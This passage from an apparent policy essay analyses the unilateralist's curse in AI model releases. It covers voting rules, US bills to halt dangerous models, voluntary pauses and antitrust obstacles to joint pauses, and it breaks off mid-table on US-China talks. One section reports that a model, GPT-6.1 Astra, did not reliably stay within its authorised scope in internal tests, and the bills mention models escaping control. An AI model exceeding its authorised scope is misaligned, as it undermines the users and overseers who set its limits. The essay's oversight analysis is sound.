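The simplest approach is deliberation, in which everyone shares their data and reasoning before deciding. But this takes time, and people who could act may not know about each other. Sharing the data may also be dangerous, as it would be if developers circulated details of how their models break into networks. Even well-informed people often disagree after deliberating.

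People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. A developer would ask what it should believe if its estimate were the highest in the group. In the paper's example, the best cut-off for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If the five developers above all used a cut-off of 1, the chance that at least one published the harmful weights would fall from 58 to 11 per cent, and the chance that none published the useful weights would be about 3 per cent.

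The remaining method is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary norm helps. If only the tallest person could decide, the risk would fall to 16 per cent, because that person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than anyone else's. More realistically, people could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if a vote isn't possible, act only when they believe most of the others would approve. National laws don't solve the problem when the effects cross borders, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

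A vote among those able to act has its own bias. It would exclude any company that decided years ago that such a model was too dangerous to train, along with the people who bear the consequences, but include every company that went ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether a party that plans to act whatever the result should be allowed to vote. They leave these questions open, but note that those able to act are at least easy to identify. That helps little with AI releases, because the five developers are the people with the most to gain from approval.

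### What the critics say

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often limit the damage. He imagines a researcher, one of many searching for malaria drugs by computer, who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. The researcher should still pass it on, because later stages of drug testing exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. By his reasoning, selling access to a few customers could serve as an early stage of testing, provided somebody watches the results and can stop the sales. If the weights are published instead, there is no later stage to catch a mistake.

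*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that the curse has done more good than harm. It lists people who defied prevailing opinion, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

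History is better evidence for letting people argue and experiment without others' consent than for letting them take irreversible actions without it. A hospital that tried hand-washing and saw no benefit could have stopped, but Australia could not undo the introduction of rabbits. Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case because it was also irreversible. However, the people who kept those documents secret had their own reasons for doing so, which makes their disapproval weak evidence about whether the leak served the common good.

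A more technical objection is that no rule is needed because rational developers already allow for the curse. Suppose each of the five has a private test that is right 75 per cent of the time, and that publication is equally likely to be good or bad. A developer with a favourable result knows that its choice matters only if the other four don't publish. If they are simply following their own tests, there are four unfavourable results against one favourable, and the odds are 27 to 1 that publication is bad. The developer should therefore not publish. But if everyone reasons this way, a decision not to publish is no evidence of an unfavourable result, and each developer might as well trust its own test.

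The solution is for each developer to publish only some of the time after a favourable result. In this example the consistent rate is about 43 per cent, and the chance that somebody publishes harmful weights is also about 43 per cent. That chance would be 76 per cent if every developer followed its own test, so rational caution removes less than half the risk. A majority vote on the test results would remove most of it, lowering the chance to 10 per cent.

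### Why firms don't fit the model

Two of the model's assumptions are false for companies: that everyone has the same goal, and that it doesn't matter who acts. A developer earns money from its own release but shares the harm with everybody else.

Suppose each developer gains an extra 0.5, on the same scale as before, from publishing its weights. It will then publish if it estimates the public value to be above −0.5. If the release's true value is −1, the chance that a given developer publishes rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five publishes rises from 58 to 84 per cent. If each were sure of receiving the extra gain, a majority vote among the five would approve the release 17 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent.

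Sharing data doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can agree with everyone about the danger and still want the revenue from releasing its system. A developer voting on a rival's release has the opposite incentive and may refuse a useful one. The power to refuse a release should therefore belong to someone who doesn't profit from the decision.

### Who should hold the power to refuse

A developer's board can already refuse a release. It has access to all the evidence and can act in a day, so it is useful as a first check. It is inadequate as the only check because investors and employees usually want the product to go on sale, and the board's decision doesn't bind the four rivals.

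An independent body could have several members with no stake in the product. To keep their errors more independent, they could each write down an estimate before hearing the others, then act on the average. But such a body needs skilled staff and access to models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), if developers can release a model when the agency misses its testing deadline, compulsory testing constrains them only to the extent that the agency can finish tests on time.

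Ministers can see secret intelligence and act overnight, and voters can remove their government. In the model above, though, one minister errs as often as one developer, and a government that wants to use the AI system itself isn't neutral. A court is more neutral and gives reasons, but judges can't test an AI system themselves and depend on the evidence the two sides bring.

For open weights, the best choice is probably an independent panel, with a court to hear appeals. For paid access, a minister's power to order a halt may be enough, because a halt can still end access after launch.

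### The bills before Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let the government halt a dangerous model. The bills differ mainly in who would decide.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of a catastrophe |
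| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Catastrophic harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody case by case; the law itself would ban release | The model meets the definition of superintelligence |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Developers wouldn't need consent before a release. To intervene, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

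The Secretary could act on a preliminary judgement, but would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, an order could take effect at once. The table shows the longest timetable if the developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect |
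| 10 | Last day to ask the Secretary for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

A court could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar one could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing for the developer, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would run that hearing.

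The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, the clause wouldn't stop an official who cited a smaller danger. Congress would have to extend it to lesser risks to prevent another surprise like the Fable 5 order.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier, which would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk it found.

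#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft sets almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it can halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. These evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be one of the companies the law regulates.

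The earlier model gives a rough estimate of the judge's effect if the Secretary and the judge are treated as independent assessors who each misjudge 16 per cent of releases. If the Secretary decides alone, 16 per cent of harmful releases go ahead and 16 per cent of useful ones are halted. If both must favour a halt, 29 per cent of harmful releases go ahead (1 − 0.841²) and 2.5 per cent of useful ones are halted. In practice the judge would rely heavily on the Department's evidence, so the judge's errors would be correlated with the Secretary's and the true figures would lie between those for the two rules.

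Requiring a judge therefore makes sense if the main danger is a government that halts models for bad reasons, as Anthropic has some grounds to fear after June. It makes less sense for open weights, because a release cannot be undone if a danger was missed. Neither text specifies how likely the catastrophe must be. A lawyer could argue either that a 1 per cent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage is a foreseeable risk or that it is far too remote to count, and which reading prevailed would matter more than the dollar figure.

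#### Rival bills and their prospects

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would let Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Lieu's office, 2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. They can't do that for copies of published weights, so a strict reading of the bill might forbid open-weight releases of the models it covers.

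Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the shutdown power as applying when systems "cause certain catastrophic incidents". If the power begins only after an incident, it can't prevent a dangerous release. According to the law firm, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. If either ability alone were enough, the ban would cover models already on sale.

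Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would allow stricter state laws. She had not released the full text of that version by 29 November.

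*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican support for almost any version, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house.

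### Appeals, conditions and time limits

During an appeal, the outcome that is easier to reverse should apply, so disputed weights should stay private until a court has ruled. If a minister halts paid access, a judge could reasonably let sales to existing customers continue during the appeal, unless the minister shows that waiting would be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would keep every order in force during a court case unless the judge decided otherwise, but it would require the court to set a schedule within 10 days.

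A refusal can cover just part of a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model for just certain people, uses or channels, or just while it lacked particular safeguards. With a similar power, a panel could let the invented developer sell access to hospital security teams in March, and to everyone else once its safeguards failed less often. Such conditions suit paid access better than open weights, because the Secretary's order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger with a copy of the weights could probably ignore it.

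If refusals have a time limit, a wrong refusal delays a release instead of blocking it permanently. Suppose a panel reviews its decision every 90 days. If it decides by majority vote, it wrongly refuses a useful release 3 per cent of the time, and the average delay from such mistakes is about 3 days. If it must be unanimous, the error rate is 58 per cent and the average delay is about 123 days.

Repeated reviews also give a harmful release more chances to be approved. If one official decides and is wrong 16 per cent of the time, four independent reviews in a year would give a harmful release a 50 per cent chance of approval. If a panel decided each review by majority vote, the chance would be 12 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with several reviews instead of several developers, because one mistaken approval is enough for the release to go ahead. A panel can limit this risk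 by refusing to reopen a case without new evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary reject repeated applications to lift an order if they contained no new evidence, but the Secretary would still have to make a new finding every 90 days to keep the order in force. For open weights, it would be safer to let a refusal stand until the developer brings better safeguards or new test results.

### The harm of refusing a useful model

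Suppose the hypothetical developer's model would help hospitals find and repair enough flaws to prevent 20 break-ins a month. Wrongly refusing its release for 90 days would then allow 60 break-ins. Few of the victims would blame the panel, because they wouldn't know the model could have protected them. But if the panel approved the model and criminals used it in even one attack, the panel's role could be widely reported. Even members who cared only about the public would therefore have good reason to refuse too often.

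Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary's test for an emergency order covers only the risk, so the Secretary could halt a model that prevents more harm than it causes. Ignoring the benefits may be sensible for the first few days of an emergency, when nobody has time to estimate them. A renewal after 90 days should include a written estimate of the losses the halt is causing and who bears them.

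A panel could also reduce the harm by refusing as little as possible. If it allowed paid access to the hypothetical developer's model and refused only the release of the weights, hospitals could still use the model and would lose much less than if the panel refused both.

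## Keeping competing developers to the rule

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes, when the developer that most overestimates the benefits of a release goes ahead with it. Rivalry can cause harmful releases even when nobody is mistaken. A developer may be certain that publishing its weights will do more harm than good, and publish them anyway because it expects a rival to do the same.

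### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose two firms have equally dangerous models, and each can wait for a consultation or release at once. The illustrative numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for a firm, counting its profit and its share of any harm.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Firm A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

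If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

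A promise to wait doesn't help, because each firm gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty can help. If F is the penalty and d is the chance that someone detects the breach, waiting becomes the better choice when

3 > 4 − dF if the other firm waits, and 0 > 1 − dF if it releases.

Both conditions reduce to dF > 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if half of all breaches are detected, and above 10 if only one in ten is. Outsiders can see that a product has gone on sale, but they may not know that its model crossed the rule's threshold or differs from the version reviewers examined.

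Now suppose that releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a model that skipped its review. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing, so it has no reason to cheat. If B releases, A still prefers to release. Each firm will therefore wait without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 3q to A and releasing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should wait if q is above one half.

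The hypothetical developer needs more assurance because it has four rivals. If a release by any one of them would defeat the purpose of waiting, and they decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to wait for there to be an even chance that all four will.

It's hard to tell which set of payoffs real companies face. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June statement by Anthropic's research institute that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company with the second set of payoffs would make that offer sincerely, but one with the first set could make the same offer and never have to act on it, as long as nobody could verify that the others had stopped.

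### Who would notice a breach, and what it would cost

| Means | Who detects a breach | What a breach costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Journalists, staff and customers | Embarrassment, and perhaps some staff and sales |
| Pledge conditional on rivals joining | The rivals, or an inspector they all accept | The rivals stop waiting too |
| Contract with a cloud provider | The provider, which sees how much computing the developer uses | Its computing power |
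| Contracts with customers | The customers or their auditors | Cancelled orders and damages |
| Insurance | The insurer, when it sets the premium or investigates a claim | A higher premium or an unpaid claim |
| Liability | Victims and courts, after the harm | Damages |
| Procurement | The government department buying the model | Government contracts |
| Licence | The regulator | Fines, or the right to operate |

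A cloud provider could refuse to host a covered model until the developer provided the lead reviewer's report. The threat is serious for a company that rents all its computers, but some large developers own theirs. A provider may also be a rival, as Google is, and could lose one of its largest customers by refusing. The threat is weaker still for open weights, because a developer can upload the files from almost anywhere.

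A customer such as a bank could take the simpler step of writing into its contract that it will use only reviewed models. If enough large buyers did so, developers would gain less from releasing early, as in the second version of the payoffs. This would affect only paid access, since people who download free weights don't sign a purchase contract.

An insurer could likewise make consultation a condition of cover. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and attacks by AI models have caused few. Insurers also cap what they pay, so a developer would have little reason to care about catastrophic damage beyond the cap.

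Courts could treat a skipped consultation as evidence of carelessness. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers should be liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey AI regulations, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's AI task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. Liability is weakest for open weights, because victims may be unable to trace an attack to a copied model.

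Governments are unreliable enforcers when they want the product, as the White House wanted Mythos Preview. Refusing to buy from a developer also has little effect if it sells mainly to private firms.

A licence has the widest reach, because it can cover developers that made no promise and signed no contract, but the fine for breaching it must be large enough to deter them. Suppose an early release earns the invented developer an extra $5 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in one Senate bill, wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of $10 million a day would, provided the regulator caught more than half of all breaches. The regulator would need a single large penalty for an open-weights release, because a daily fine makes sense only while the developer can still end the violation.

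### The record of voluntary restraint

#### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Semafor describes it as a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge.

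In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the policy says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A firm in the first payoff table that expects its rivals to release reasons the same way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company recast some of its stricter protections as recommendations for the whole industry, but did not weaken any protection already in place. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

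The argument for the change is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. The company could rewrite its pledge when keeping it looked disadvantageous, and outsiders had no effective way to object. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. That loss of trust also makes conditional pledges harder to use, since they work only if each company believes the others.

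#### The calls for coordinated pacing

Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August under new security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough.

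By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This commitment didn't require either company to delay anything.

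Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company was also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to make its successors more capable.

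Outsiders can check very little about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A developer that wants people to believe its pledge could therefore include it in a document that investors can sue over.

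Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day despite the delay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay.

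#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back.

This is the strongest case for trusting companies' own judgement, since a finished product was weeks from launch. But a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell, so a company might withhold it to protect its customers and reputation, even if it cared about no one else. The hypothetical developer has less commercial reason to withhold its model, because the model does what paying users ask and the harm falls on other people.

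Companies do sometimes accept a real loss by holding a model back, as Anthropic appears to have done with Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that keeping it back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. But in each of these cases, the developer chose when to stop and when to resume, and its rivals did not have to wait.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to expect voluntary restraint to last. On 30 November, leaders of both cited their companies' recent pauses while asking for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

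### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

A contract between competing firms could give each firm assurance about the others, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release their products.

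A court may not accept public safety as a defence of the pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who buy nothing from them. But to find out, a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation, and the company would owe damages of three times the loss if they were wrong.

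In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the best-developed scheme for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the developers had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of the proposal's several versions.

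| Version of the 2023 scheme | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

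The form of pause that carries the least legal risk also gives developers the least assurance that their competitors will comply. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The case relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and his policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking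 for a waiver shows the companies knew the antitrust risk. These are only allegations, and agreeing with a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing on a launch date. Still, the case gives every developer a reason to say less in public about delaying releases.

European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, and it also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official, discussing pricing software in March, said the Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. By the same logic, two AI developers that told each other their launch dates could face Commission action even if neither promised to wait.

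Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement under this exception among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. Their customers got lower electricity bills in return. If AI developers agreed to delay a model, its buyers would get it later, and most of the benefit would go to people who might otherwise have been attacked. It would also be hard to show that a pause by all the leading developers didn't eliminate competition.

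A consultation rule carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause if each developer consults an outside reviewer separately and then decides for itself. The 30-day and 60-day standstills are the difficult part, because developers that set those periods together would be agreeing on when to sell.

### Ways round the problem

Amodei's essay suggests government mediation, with officials convening the companies. The officials could limit the talks to technical dangers and stop anyone from mentioning prices or launch dates. But a government's presence doesn't make an agreement lawful. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that federal officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies that had schemed to raise prices.

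Competition officials can give developers firmer guidance in writing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the Justice Department's business reviews, in which a company submits a planned collaboration and learns whether the department intends to challenge it. The article also discusses a 2014 statement by the US competition authorities that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. That statement would be a good model for guidance on developers warning one another about a failed safeguard, but it doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A favourable review letter also wouldn't stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

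A standards body could write the threshold, the test and the contents of the notice, and leave each developer to decide whether to comply. Buyers, insurers or a regulator could then require developers to meet the standard. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks such a body could work under existing law. Another warns that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors. Giving outsiders most of the votes in the body would reduce that danger.

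AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, described the request as moat-digging. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Most of the Chamber's experts also oppose an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. Their caution is justified because a broad exemption would protect agreements to save money by releasing worse products as well as agreements to finish safety tests. If Congress did pass an exemption, it could limit it to agreements to wait for an outside review, require a public record of the talks and set an expiry date.

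A law requiring the wait would be better than permission to agree on one. Felstead points out that a company obeying a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. A statute also binds companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. He considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term, but he was writing in June, before the two companies' November appeals and the Democrats' victories in Congress.

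### Firms outside the agreement

One developer that refuses to wait can undo an agreement among the rest. Suppose the invented developer and three of its rivals promise to wait if everyone does. If a fourth rival refuses, the promises never take effect. If the others wait anyway, that rival gets the reward for releasing alone. Amodei gives this as a reason for regulation, which, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

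If the duty depends on what a model can do, the rule can cover new entrants without a membership list, and it needs no exception for small firms. Most small companies build products on other developers' models or train less capable ones of their own, so the rule would rarely apply to them.

Open-weight developers matter most, because their models have been only months behind the leading closed ones. If a rule exempted them, closed developers would lose sales while they waited, and the public would gain only a short delay. Developers abroad are harder to hold to the rule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development and, because that is far longer than the American lead over China, probably an international agreement.

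### Does the rule protect incumbents?

The American Conservative argues that regulation would create an AI cartel, because only rich, established firms could afford it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers couldn't enter the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but not from Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Semafor editor Reed Albergotti says that slowing down could also save the leaders money, since each new model costs more than the last.

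The objection is partly right, because the same review cost weighs more on a smaller developer. A $2 million review would cost 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 20 per cent for one with sales of $10 million. Waiting is also harder on a newcomer. During a 60-day standstill, an established firm can keep selling last year's model, while a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses about $20 million.

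Amodei answers that the rules should cover only companies at or near the leading edge. But according to UA.News, his November essay doesn't specify how much computing or what level of capability would trigger the rules, and he would leave that to a regulator. Until someone sets the threshold, start-ups can't know whether the rules would cover them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he also replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies. An equal wait for everyone doesn't quite do that, because a leader three months ahead of a rival would still be three months ahead after both had waited 60 days.

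The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a better defence, which UA.News summarises. Industries usually capture their regulators in private over many years, but the public debate over AI regulation is loud, and business has less power over issues that voters care about. This argument is more convincing for a law that Congress debates than for the secret American review framework.

A rule can remove much of established firms' advantage without exempting dangerous models. The government could pay for small developers' reviews and schedule them first, and it could bar established firms from voting on a newcomer's release. Regulators could also publish how long each company waited, which would show whether start-ups face slower reviews.

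Open-weight developers would still carry a heavier burden because nobody can recall released weights, and this would favour companies that sell access to their models. But the exemption for weights no more capable than those already public would cover most open-weight releases.

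## Consultation between governments before a release

A national rule binds developers in one country, but their models also affect people elsewhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people abroad can download them the same day. If it sells access only at home, foreign hospitals can't use the model to find their own security weaknesses, while a criminal with an account can still use it to attack them.

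A foreign government could reasonably ask for a warning, access for testing, time to repair its systems or a say in the decision.

| Request | What the foreign government could do with it | What it costs the country of release |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | Tell hospitals and banks when to expect new attacks | Foreigners learn the launch date and roughly what the model can do |
| Access for testing | Try the model on copies of its own systems | A foreign agency, perhaps with its own hackers, gets to use the model |
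| Time for repairs | Fix the flaws that the tests find | The developer loses sales while it waits |
| A say | Object, or refuse | It gives up some control over its own industry |

Warning other governments before a release does little good if they have no time for repairs, and the warning may be too vague to act on if nobody abroad can test the model. When a developer sells access to a model, a government can already forbid sales on its own territory, so it mainly needs the warning, time for repairs and a way to test the model. It can't keep published weights out, so it has a stronger case for a say in their release.

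### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The two governments held the first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks in New York in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it isn't clear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

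In November Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list testing before release. Exchanging practices would also fall well short of giving notice, because two governments can compare test methods without revealing which model they are testing or when it will be released.

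The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Officials and reporters say the meeting produced several results.

| Reported result | Who described it | Status |
|---|---|---|
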